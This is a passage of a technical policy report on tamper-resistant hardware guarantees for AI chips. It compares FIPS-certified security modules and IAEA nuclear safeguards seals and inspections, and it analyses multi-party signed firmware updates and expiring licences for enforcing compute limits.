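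Manufacturers have changed HSMs in response to attacks. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages from 2001 by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, traces HSMs to early security modules that erased their secrets when someone opened the lid. Attackers drilled through the lid, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors and later set the circuits in epoxy resin. When attackers got through the resin too, manufacturers embedded fine conductors in it and made the module erase its keys if a conductor broke. By 2001, IBM's 4758, a card costing about $4,000, combined such a barrier with sensors for cold and X-rays.

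### Four levels of physical protection

Few buyers can test such defences themselves, so the US government has a standard for them, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, according to *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the product and sends the results to a validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the programme's reviewers are satisfied, they issue a certificate, normally for five years. US federal agencies must use validated cryptography, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected.

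| Level | Physical protection required | What the laboratory checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | That the parts are of commercial quality |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating | That opening the module leaves visible traces |
| 3 | A strong casing, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover | That forcing the casing would probably wreck the module, and that opening a cover erases the keys |
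| 4 | A sensing barrier around the whole module | That breaking through from any side erases the keys, and that abnormal temperatures or voltages don't weaken the protection |

The laboratory also rates other areas, such as key management and design, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. A 2003 listing on the software company Cryptsoft's website shows the 4758 and its operating system at an overall Level 3, although the card's physical security was at Level 4.

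Level 2 roughly matches what a flexHEG needs if it is used only to back up claims. Even Level 4 only requires a device to erase its secrets, so the permanent disablement that Petrie and Aarne want as protection against an openly hostile state goes beyond the standard.

The consultancy Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 adds tests at the higher levels for attacks that leave the casing intact, such as working out a key from a device's power use. The previous version, FIPS 140-2, made such defences optional, and the certificates for IBM's recent Level 4 cards mark them as not applicable. The cards may still have these defences, but their Level 4 rating doesn't show that they do.

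### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one version of a module in a particular configuration. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a post on the security blog 808bits, points out that the test doesn't cover the application using the module, the access controls around the module or the people who operate it. Some certificates don't concern physical protection at all. For example, NIST lists the cryptographic software of the Go programming language at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable.

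The owner may also be free to leave the certified configuration. A sales engineer at a large HSM vendor told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch FIPS mode off. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but the option would be unacceptable in a flexHEG, because the device has to restrain its owner.

Validated products have had serious flaws as well. According to 808bits, a certified YubiKey (a small device for logging in securely) was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests that FIPS requires. NIST's standards also once included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency designed with a backdoor. That would probably worry a rival state more than an ordinary bug. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NIST's partner in the validation programme, is part of Canada's signals intelligence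 agency. A rival government might accept the ISO requirements but would probably insist on using its own laboratories.

Certification also fits poorly with a device whose firmware and rules are meant to change. IBM's security policy for its 4770 card, in a copy on the certificate database sec-certs, covers fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates. Certifying a new version can also be slow. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of the widely used OpenSSL software, which gained new algorithms in April 2025 but received the certificate covering them only in November 2026, about 19 months later. A flexHEG that needed new firmware every three months would go through six versions in that time. Minor changes might pass faster, but owners could still have to choose between certified firmware and current firmware.

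A laboratory could avoid this by certifying the enclosure and the update mechanism once and leaving the changeable rules out of the certification. The 4758 was divided in a similar way, and its best-known failure was in the uncertified part.

### What went wrong with the IBM 4758

Petrie and Aarne say that nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices, but they add in a footnote that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken". They cite the Cambridge account, which describes an attack on the card's software, not its enclosure.

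The card's hardware and firmware had passed FIPS 140 validation at Level 4 and its operating system at Level 3. The attack worked through the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), banking software that IBM supplied free with the card and that had never been validated. The University of Cambridge researchers said they had not broken the FIPS validation. They described a physical attack on the card as hard and knew of no successful one.

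A bank insider with the right permission, acting alone, could obtain every key the software could export, using about 20 minutes with the card, $995 of extra equipment and two days of computing. The researchers thought three or four people in a bank might have the necessary access. According to the University of Cambridge account, the attack was due purely to faults in the software's specification. The card was carrying out permitted commands, so its tamper sensors had nothing to detect.

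IBM's CCA team had known about this type of attack for almost a year when the researchers published it in November 2001. By February 2002, IBM had released a corrected version that prevented any one person from both changing a key and vouching for it. That month Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, that no attacks on a 4758 by this method had been reported. The new version also fixed some unrelated programming errors, which the researchers presumed IBM had found because the publicity made it look more closely.

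The case is therefore stronger evidence of a danger in the rules than of a weakness in enclosures. An owner could send a flexHEG certain commands, such as a request to sign a receipt or start a session. If some permitted sequence of commands produced a false receipt, the enclosure would stay intact and an inspector would find no signs of tampering. Auditors would have to examine the command interface after every update, because a new rule could make an old command unsafe.

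### Level 4 after September 2026

Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. At least two of IBM's cards, the 4769 and the 4770, have FIPS 140-2 certificates that expire on 21 September 2026, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and NIST's *Certificate #4558* respectively. NIST's *Certificate #3164* lists an earlier card, the 4767, as already retired.

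NIST had long planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its "Historical" list on that date. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day and updated two days later, treats the move as going ahead as planned. Federal agencies may keep using Historical modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones. The change is administrative and did not make IBM's cards easier to open.

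It is unclear whether any device has since reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-3. The status of the Private Machines product is also unclear, although it would have moved to the Historical list too if its certificate was under the old standard. The Canadian company Crypto4A (2026) and Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies both announced Level 3 validations under FIPS 140-3 in the summer of 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*, the Thales modules were the first US-made HSMs to reach that level under the new standard. A lack of Level 4 certificates wouldn't prove that strong enclosures had disappeared, because a device rated Level 3 overall can have a Level 4 enclosure, as the 4758 did in 2003.

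Certified parts for the quantum-resistant signatures that Petrie and Aarne want are also scarce. In December 2026 Hurst counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3, of which 14 covered ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for such signatures. Eight of those were for software and six were for HSMs.

### What carries over to AI accelerators

Sensing and key erasure have the best record. Manufacturers have sold HSMs with both for decades, and no public attack has defeated the enclosures of the current Level 4 devices. The 4758 had its backup batteries outside the sealed part, as the 2024 interim report allows for flexHEGs. But this record is weaker evidence of security against states, which would have little reason to announce a successful attack.

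Independent testing also carries over from HSMs, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a process like FIPS 140-3 for the guarantee processor. Laboratories would need new tests for features that HSMs lack, including a tamper response that destroys the accelerator and an enclosure wall that lets out a great deal of heat.

Heat is the clearest physical difference between HSMs and AI chips. IBM's 4770 plugs into a PCIe slot, and sec-certs' *IBM 4770-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists standard-power and low-power versions without giving a wattage. A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, which would be the card's limit if it drew all its power from the slot.

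| Device | Power | Multiple of a 75 W card |
|---|---|---|
| HSM powered only by its PCIe slot | Up to 75 W | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 16 |
| Nvidia Rubin at full speed | 2,300 W | 31 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227,000 W | About 3,000 |

Size is less of a problem if the enclosure only has to fit around a single PCIe card. Manufacturers also sell accelerators in this form, and a full-length card measures about 31 by 11 centimetres. A rack more than two metres tall is far larger than the devices HSM makers have experience with. Cost could be a problem at either size. If sealing each accelerator cost as much as a 4758 did in 2001, it would add 10% to the price of a $40,000 accelerator. On Petrie and Aarne's scale, owners would accept that increase only with high-level political support.

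The biggest difference between HSMs and sealed AI chips is the owner's motive: a bank wants its HSM to work, while a chip's owner may want to defeat the enclosure. The bank's enemies are outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee, who may get only a few minutes alone with the device before someone notices. IBM could therefore fix the 4758's software by dividing a sensitive task between two people. That wouldn't restrain a company or state that wanted to cheat, because both people would be working for it. Such an owner could also keep its devices in its own laboratory for months and practise on as many as it could spare. Most evidence about HSM security comes from easier conditions, and FIPS tests do not reproduce the resources of a state.

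Secrecy makes today's best enclosures hard for rival states to trust, but it may not be essential. The Cambridge researchers noted that extensive documentation on the 4758's protection mechanisms was public, including papers by its engineers, yet they knew of no successful physical attack on it. This documentation was less detailed than the full manufacturing plans a rival state might demand, but the example shows that a maker can publish the main principles of a strong enclosure without making it easy to defeat.

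## Seals, cameras and inspections in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards resemble a flexHEG between rival states more than HSMs do, because they deal with owners who might want to cheat, while HSMs mostly protect owners who want their devices to work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. The material stays in the state's own facilities, where its staff handle it every day. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two each. According to the IAEA, a core group of about 275 inspectors does this work, so most sites have no inspector present most of the time.

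### Continuity of knowledge

The basic method of nuclear safeguards is accounting. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Repeating these checks at every visit would be slow and expensive, so the IAEA tries to keep earlier results valid. An inspector who has measured the contents of a cask closes it with a seal. If the seal and the cask are intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

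A flexHEG would depend on the same kind of chain. Testers can examine a guarantee processor closely only before the factory closes the enclosure. Anyone who later accepts its signatures relies on the enclosure to keep that examination valid.

Cameras cover places that a seal cannot close, such as a pond where operators have to move spent fuel. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a camera must take at least two pictures of any item being moved, so that reviewers can see its direction. If the fastest possible removal kept an item in view for 20 minutes, one picture every 10 minutes would be enough. The cameras authenticate their images, and some send them directly to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. By a later count, the IAEA had over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place.

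Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices, such as two different types of seal or a seal and a camera, so that no single trick or fault could defeat both.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that remote monitoring in Ukraine helped maintain continuity of knowledge where the war limited inspectors' access. It also reports that the seals, cameras and sensors were available more than 99.9% of the time. In September 2025, the IAEA (2025) stated that the June attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had led to a complete suspension of inspections. In November it reported that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities, but that the status of Iran's enriched uranium still needed urgent attention. If a flexHEG agreement relied on inspections, they could be interrupted in the same way.

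### The seals and how inspectors check them

IAEA seals show whether someone has opened a container but don't prevent it. Each has a random feature or a secret that an intruder would have to copy to avoid detection.

| Seal | What identifies it | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Random scratches and solder smears inside the cap | They cut the wire and take the seal to Vienna, where staff compare it with earlier images |
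| COBRA fibre-optic seal | Closing the seal cuts some of the fibre's cores at random | They shine light through the fibre on site and compare the pattern with the original |
| Ultrasonic bolt | A random arrangement of metal discs | They send sound pulses through it, even under water, and look for a pin that breaks on removal |
| Electronic optical seal (EOSS) | Secret keys stored inside | They read its record of every opening and closing |

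The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. One type, the metal cap, dates from the 1960s. Taking these seals to Vienna allows a careful examination but delays the result. A new passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld device is gradually replacing the metal cap.

Inspectors also have to check the seal's wire and the container. Someone could cut through the wall of a cask and weld it shut again without touching the seal. For some casks, the IAEA uses a laser to map cracks, pits and dents in the surface, and compares the map with an earlier one.

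The EOSS is the seal most like a flexHEG enclosure. It sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds, and a foil of fine wires lines its housing. If someone opens or drills the housing, the seal erases its keys and can no longer authenticate its records. The main batteries sit in an outer compartment, where IAEA staff can replace them. An emergency battery inside, which lasts about ten years, ensures the seal always has enough power to erase the keys. This solves the problem of powering tamper sensors during storage and transport, although the EOSS, unlike a flexHEG enclosure, has no hot accelerator inside. By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun replacing the EOSS with a newer electronic seal at eight facilities in four states.

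### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than 15 years testing seals. Defeating a seal meant opening and resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. An early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia), reported defeating all 94 seals examined. By 2006, the total had reached 244 kinds (Johnston, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*). The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one practised person using only low-tech methods.

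| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the time an attack took. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) adds that 19% of the 244 kinds of seal, or about 46, played a role in nuclear safeguards.

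The evidence that inspectors would miss these attacks is more mixed. The team developed 393 attacks. For 7% of them, seal users or inspectors failed to notice the tampering in blind or double-blind tests, and for another 7% they did so in informal tests. For 52%, the users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. In a separate, more direct test in 2006, a college student on the team tampered with packaging by simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts spotted it no better than by random guessing.

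Johnston found simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, most often changes to how people install and inspect the seals. Inspectors also needed training with samples of defeated seals. The IAEA has since introduced new seals, and independent assessors look for weaknesses in every system it authorises. The 2006 figures may therefore not describe its current equipment.

Johnston also identified a basic flaw in conventional seals. They have to preserve the evidence of a break-in until someone inspects them, which gives an intruder time to hide the damage or fit a counterfeit. He proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores secret information at installation and erases it when someone opens the container. Inspectors detect the break-in from the missing secret, so the intruder has no damage to repair. The EOSS and HSMs use the same principle when they erase their keys. His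 results therefore count most heavily against a flexHEG enclosure that relies only on visible damage. The tamper-evident design that Petrie and Aarne would build first could take this form.

### One seal and thousands

Petrie and Aarne ask less of a tamper-evident enclosure than Johnston asked of a seal. For verification, they want it to ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. An owner who secretly opened one accelerator would gain little towards a forbidden training run that needed thousands.

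If the enclosures were as weak as the seals Johnston tested, the labour needed to defeat them would not be much of an obstacle. At the median time and cost per seal, one practised person could defeat 16,000 seals in about 191 hours, using roughly $1,440 in supplies. Protection would have to come mainly from random inspection, because inspectors are more likely to pick an altered device when more devices have been altered.

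The IAEA calculates the chance of detection from two parts: the chance that the sample includes an altered item, and the chance that the examination identifies it as altered. If *f* is the share of devices altered, *d* the chance of recognising an altered device and *n* the number of devices checked, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose an owner has altered 5% of the devices in a large cluster and inspectors check 60 chosen at random. If they always spot tampering in the devices they check, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. That chance falls the more often they miss tampering.

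| Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 90% | 94% | 66 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The IAEA often aims for a detection probability below 95%. Its common low, medium and high levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. If 5% of devices were altered and every examination were perfect, inspectors could reach these levels by checking 5, 14 and 45 devices.

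The table is optimistic in one respect, because it treats every examination as a separate chance to notice the tampering. An owner would probably use the same method on every device, and the 71 experts who did no better than guessing show that inspectors could realistically be unable to detect that method at all. If there is an even chance that their technique can detect it, sixty checks would succeed only about 48% of the time, and no number of checks could raise that above 50% without a better technique.

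Examining a few devices thoroughly in a laboratory may therefore be more useful than inspecting many quickly. Inspectors could remove 60 accelerators a year from a cluster of 16,000 and take them apart, much as the IAEA cuts off metal cap seals. Even if this destroyed all 60, the owner would lose less than 0.4% of the cluster a year, or 1.5% over four years. That is within the 1–2% of added cost that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would normally tolerate.

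Inspectors can also wrongly suspect honest owners. If they did so for one untouched device in a hundred, checking 60 untouched devices would carry a 45% chance of at least one false suspicion. The IAEA's sampling rules allow a follow-up sample when inspectors find a defect in the first, and a flexHEG inspectorate would need something similar.

Like the factory testing that Aarne and Petrie propose, random checks do little against a thief who needs only one device to steal a model. If one of 16,000 devices were altered, 60 perfect checks would have about a 0.4% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to check 15,200 devices to have a 95% chance. Sampling can help enforce a limit on large training runs, but protecting a model from theft has to depend on the enclosure itself.

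### Equipment that rivals can share

Inspection equipment also has to be acceptable to both the state and the IAEA. The state may fear that an IAEA camera is spying on its plant, and the IAEA may fear that the state has altered the camera. The IAEA's current generation of cameras keeps the sensitive parts in a sealed core, so that outside technicians can replace other parts without casting doubt on the data. Public-key signatures on the images let another inspectorate or a state share the same camera. The IAEA agrees on written procedures for shared equipment to keep its conclusions independent.

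A 2003 article that Johnston co-wrote for Disarmament Diplomacy criticised the IAEA for adopting seals developed for domestic use in the US, including the metal cap, with very minor changes. A domestic seal mainly has to reveal tampering by a thief or a dishonest employee, whereas an international one may have to reveal tampering by the state that runs the facility.

Aarne and Petrie object to adapting commercial chip security for flexHEGs because manufacturers hurry to release new chips, plan for weaker attackers than flexHEGs would face, and sell to buyers who cannot judge the security well. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt an interim standard based on existing technology, and then to establish a trusted design in one or more of three ways.

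The quickest option is an international review of an existing design, in which experts ask for a justification of every choice. This suits software and the logic of the guarantee processor, because reviewers can use formal methods to check their correctness. Physical defences are harder to check this way, and their weaknesses may be harder to spot than those in cryptography.

For the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards a new design that rivals develop together. Each side would have to justify its choices during the work, so a feature that made sense only as a backdoor would stand out. The partners could choose options that no major participant objected to. This would probably take longer than a review, a serious drawback if states want an agreement quickly.

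If rival blocs cannot work together that closely, each could supply its own version of the critical parts. Two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, would do the same work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would also make an enclosure, one inside the other, so neither could tamper with the device without defeating the other's enclosure. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs wouldn't collude.

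Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which by their earlier scale would need strong political backing. They don't discuss the risk that a backdoored processor, though unable to forge a receipt by itself, could deliberately give a wrong answer and lock the device. Each bloc might then be able to switch off the other's chips. With three processors, the other two could outvote the backdoored one. A second enclosure would also make the chip harder to cool.

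In another version, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not do this with guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival.

### Overseeing production

The factory must also follow the trusted design. Besides the resident observers and random testing described earlier, Aarne and Petrie propose checking factory staff for links to intelligence agencies. They also propose publishing the oversight procedures, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

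Aarne and Petrie also propose testing the oversight by attacking it. Selected groups, including intelligence agencies, would try to get compromised devices through production and receive a reward if they succeeded. Independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version would make production a less attractive target than the finished devices. That is plausible for large batches, but it can't be tested until such a system exists.

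Oversight would also cover chips made without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose registering data centres, chip factories and some of the machines inside them, with inspectors looking for unregistered clusters and production lines. The IAEA has a similar duty to confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Its inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloth and check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared work. Computation leaves no comparable residue, so an inspector could not tell from an emptied data hall what its chips had calculated.

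Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to fill part of that gap, as they have by identifying undeclared nuclear facilities. Agencies could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images or notice when AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour.

### Fuel casks and server racks

Nuclear safeguards methods transfer most easily to chips that nobody is using. Accelerators in a warehouse, in transit or waiting for destruction can sit in sealed containers under a camera, much like stored nuclear fuel. An installed rack is harder to seal and monitor this way because it gives off heat, needs repairs and is running workloads.

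A seal on a cask only has to hold a lid shut, but a chip's enclosure also has to let heat and data through. Many IAEA seals stay closed for months or years, and ultrasonic seals can last for decades. By contrast, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 23 to 38 supervised repairs a day, by the earlier estimate. Over a year, that would be roughly three to five times the number of field activities the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2024, although a repair and a field activity may differ in length.

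Frequent repairs would also make cameras less useful, because the IAEA finds that cameras work best where few activities could be mistaken for a removal. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras in data centres, installed by a trusted party and positioned so that the video reveals nothing about the computations. Software could reduce the work of reviewing the images. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven Canadian facilities and reported that it saved inspectors substantial time. Sealed replacement trays would help more, because reviewers could follow the trays in and out.

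Inspectors would also have less time to catch the misuse of chips than the diversion of nuclear material. A state that diverts nuclear material may still have to process it and build a weapon, and the IAEA classes any route that takes two years or less as "near term". A cheat can use a chip immediately, without moving it from its rack. An intact seal also shows that the fuel is still in the cask, but only the guarantee processor can show what the accelerator in an intact enclosure has computed.

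Unlike a fuel cask, the guarantee processor depends on software. A flaw in its firmware could affect every device at once without damaging any enclosure, as in the attack on the IBM 4758. The share of compromised devices in the sampling formula would then be 100%, but inspectors would recognise none of them by physical examination. Attestation would partly compensate for this by letting inspectors query every device each day instead of examining 60 a year. The IAEA already collects status data from its remote equipment every night. Daily queries would expose a device running unapproved firmware but not a flaw in the approved version, so auditors would have to find that flaw before the update went out.

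## How rules are changed and how changes can be limited

Attestation can show which firmware a device is running, but it doesn't determine who may change that firmware. On most devices, the manufacturer has that authority. In cars, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), the carmaker holds a root key that authorises the intermediate keys used to sign firmware. Anyone who gains control of the signing keys can send malicious firmware to many vehicles, all of which will accept it as genuine. Rival states also have reason to distrust the manufacturer itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a chip designer's usual authority to sign firmware among the problems to solve.

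A flexHEG would instead use *k*-of-*n* approval, in which the device stores the public keys of *n* named parties and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes "multiparty cryptographic control" as speculative. Counting signatures is unlikely to be the obstacle, since software distributors already do it. The harder problems are making an unwilling owner install an approved update and limiting what the signers can demand.

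### One update from proposal to running device

Suppose seven states share control of the rules, any five can approve a change, and the current rules block training runs above 10²⁶ operations. One state proposes lowering the limit to 10²⁵ and publishes the source code. The others review it and compile the firmware themselves. If their copies match, each state that agrees signs a hash of the firmware with its private key. The update consists of the firmware and a list of signatures, each labelled with the signer's name.

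Nobody has to protect the update on its way to the data centre, because any alteration would invalidate the signatures. An owner can download it or carry it in on a drive. For sites cut off from the internet, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out.

Each device should check the update itself. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that in Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, a car's smaller control computers recheck the software they receive from the main computer, in case an attacker controls the main computer.

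Petrie and Aarne set out the *k*-of-*n* check as a short program. In words, the guarantee processor does the following:

1. It calculates the hash of the firmware it has received.
2. It takes a signature from the list and looks up the signer among its authorised parties. It ignores signers it doesn't recognise.
3. It also ignores any signer it has already counted, so one state cannot supply all five signatures.
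4. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the count goes up by one.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

This program checks only who signed, so it would accept an old release again if it had five genuine signatures. The device therefore also needs rollback protection. *FAARM* (2025), a security framework for Arm's Mali GPUs, uses the usual method. The signature covers both the firmware and a small file containing the firmware's version number, and the device accepts only a number higher than the last one it accepted. A flexHEG's signatures would also have to cover the expiry date, or the owner could edit it.

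Once the update has passed, the guarantee processor installs it, raises the stored minimum version number and attests to the new ruleset. The increase in the minimum should be checked separately. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, notes that a chip can run any signed release above its stored minimum, so a chip with new firmware and an old minimum could go back to a release with a known flaw. He recommends including the stored minimum in the attestation.

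### Who can impose a rule and who can block one

Any *k* parties can impose a rule, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one by refusing to sign, because that leaves only *k* − 1 possible signers.

| Approval rule | Parties needed to impose a rule | Parties needed to block one | Parties that must sign twice to approve two conflicting updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
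| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Going from 3 of 5 signatures to 5 of 7 makes a rule harder to impose without making it harder to block. A thief would need five stolen keys instead of three, and both systems could still pass updates after two parties had lost their keys. The last column is 2*k* − *n*, the smallest possible overlap between two groups of *k* signers. Under 3 of 5, that overlap is one signer, so one dishonest party could be enough for two incompatible rulesets to be in force at once.

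An update is less likely to pass when the approval threshold is high. If each party had an independent 90% chance of supporting an update, it would pass 99% of the time when 3 of 5 parties must approve, 97% when 5 of 7 must and 48% when all 7 must. States' decisions are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how much harder it is to reach unanimity.

Aarne and Petrie would allow some states more votes than others, and think that even a large multinational company might negotiate a vote. They say that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block rules alone, but it needs one more than that. If a rule needs 5 of 7 votes, a state with two votes cannot block it alone, because the other five votes are enough to pass it.

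They doubt that major states would accept being outvoted, because the others could write a ruleset that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. Their basic configuration therefore has a small set of approvers, each with a veto. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the approvers' public keys would go into the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver.

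If each approver has a veto, new restrictions can go no further than the most risk-tolerant approver will allow. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them is very risk-tolerant. A state that can't predict whether it will be ahead or behind in AI might prefer a supermajority rule, which could restrain whichever country took the lead.

### Different thresholds for different changes

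Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a fixed range. In the seven-state example, new code might need five signatures, while moving the training limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ might need four. The range would have to be part of the code, so that four states could not widen it on their own.

Software distributors have long divided signing power in a similar way. The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of libraries and file formats for protecting software updates even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles use, and the targets role signs descriptions of the software. The snapshot and timestamp roles confirm which versions are current. *ASSURED* advises keeping the root keys offline, since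 whoever controls them can replace all the others. A flexHEG's approvers could likewise use one set of keys for routine updates and keep a separate set, for changing the list of approvers, in a vault.

That list of signers is the most sensitive thing an update can change, because under a 5-of-7 rule, five states could use an update to remove the other two. FINOS's *tool release metadata*, a TUF-based specification from a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a stricter procedure for new lists. Enough of both the old and the new signers must approve each new list, and devices must go through every version in order. This keeps outsiders from replacing the signers and ensures that the new signers have working keys, but it doesn't protect a minority that the others want to remove.

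Requiring all seven signatures for this one change would protect the minority, but a state that lost its key could never replace it, since the replacement would need the missing signature. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* recommends keeping several independent root keys in different places, so that the remaining ones can approve a substitute for a lost one. Each approver could do this internally, for example by holding three keys, any two of which count as its signature. It would then keep its veto, and losing one key would not stop everyone from changing the list.

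### Voluntary and compulsory updates

An owner who uses a flexHEG only to back up claims can decide when to update. Petrie and Aarne note that each claim identifies the guarantees it refers to, so a verifier who wants evidence under the new rules can reject a claim made under the old ones. Owners can't have this choice when a flexHEG is used to enforce rules, because an owner who disliked a new rule would keep the old firmware.

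Aarne and Petrie consider letting owners install updates themselves, relying on attestation and the threat of retaliation. If devices allowed a return to older firmware, a state could install an update, attest to it and then reinstall the old version. If devices prevented this, a state could wait until its rivals had updated and then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbade.

They therefore prefer updates that expire. Each update contains its expiry date, and the device locks after that date unless the owner has installed a newer update. An update's lifetime might be one month at first, so that owners install fixes quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten it again if AI started to change faster.

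Petrie and Aarne describe another method, in which the accelerator's licence must be renewed regularly and each licence specifies a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if it has run too long without a licence or if its firmware is older than the minimum. The approvers can therefore make a new version compulsory at the next licence renewal instead of waiting for the old firmware to expire. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a milder variant, in which a chip without a licence continues at reduced capacity.

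Both methods need a way to measure time. Earlier designs for export controls avoided a calendar clock by counting the chip's cycles. In Petrie's example, a licence allows one particular chip 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second. Owners could stockpile such licences and keep running their chips after the regulator had stopped issuing them, whereas a licence with a calendar date would expire even if unused. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

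In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it loses power. This is a problem for the operation counter described earlier, which restarts every accelerator before each job. Without rewritable secure memory in the flexHEG, owners would need a new licence for every job.

The stored version number also has a physical limit. Many chips record such numbers by permanently blowing tiny fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each new version used one fuse, 100 fuses would last 25 years with an update every three months, or about eight years with monthly updates. At the rate Davidad has suggested for emergencies, one update every ten minutes, they would last about 17 hours. Frequent updates would need another kind of protected counter. Petrie also describes an alternative to stored licence records, in which the chip sends the regulator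 a request containing a random number and waits for a signed reply. Someone would then have to carry messages out of the data centre as well as in.

### A three-month lifetime in practice

Suppose ruleset 12 allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations and expires on 1 April. On 1 February, the approvers sign ruleset 13, which lowers the limit to 10²⁵. An owner who objects can stay on ruleset 12 for another 59 days. A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at peak speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in 37 days, so the owner has time for a run ten times larger than the new limit allows, and the device would allow it.

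Monthly licences would shorten the delay to a month at most, but the same cluster could reach 10²⁵ operations in less than four days. Only licences that expired sooner than that would reliably stop it. Renewing licences that often would burden every owner, so Petrie and Aarne suggest automating delivery through a data diode.

Slow approvers could also delay the update. If they didn't finish ruleset 13 until 10 April, every device would be locked for nine days, losing about 2.5% of a year's computing. The guarantee processor would have to keep running during the lock so that it could check and install the update that ends it.

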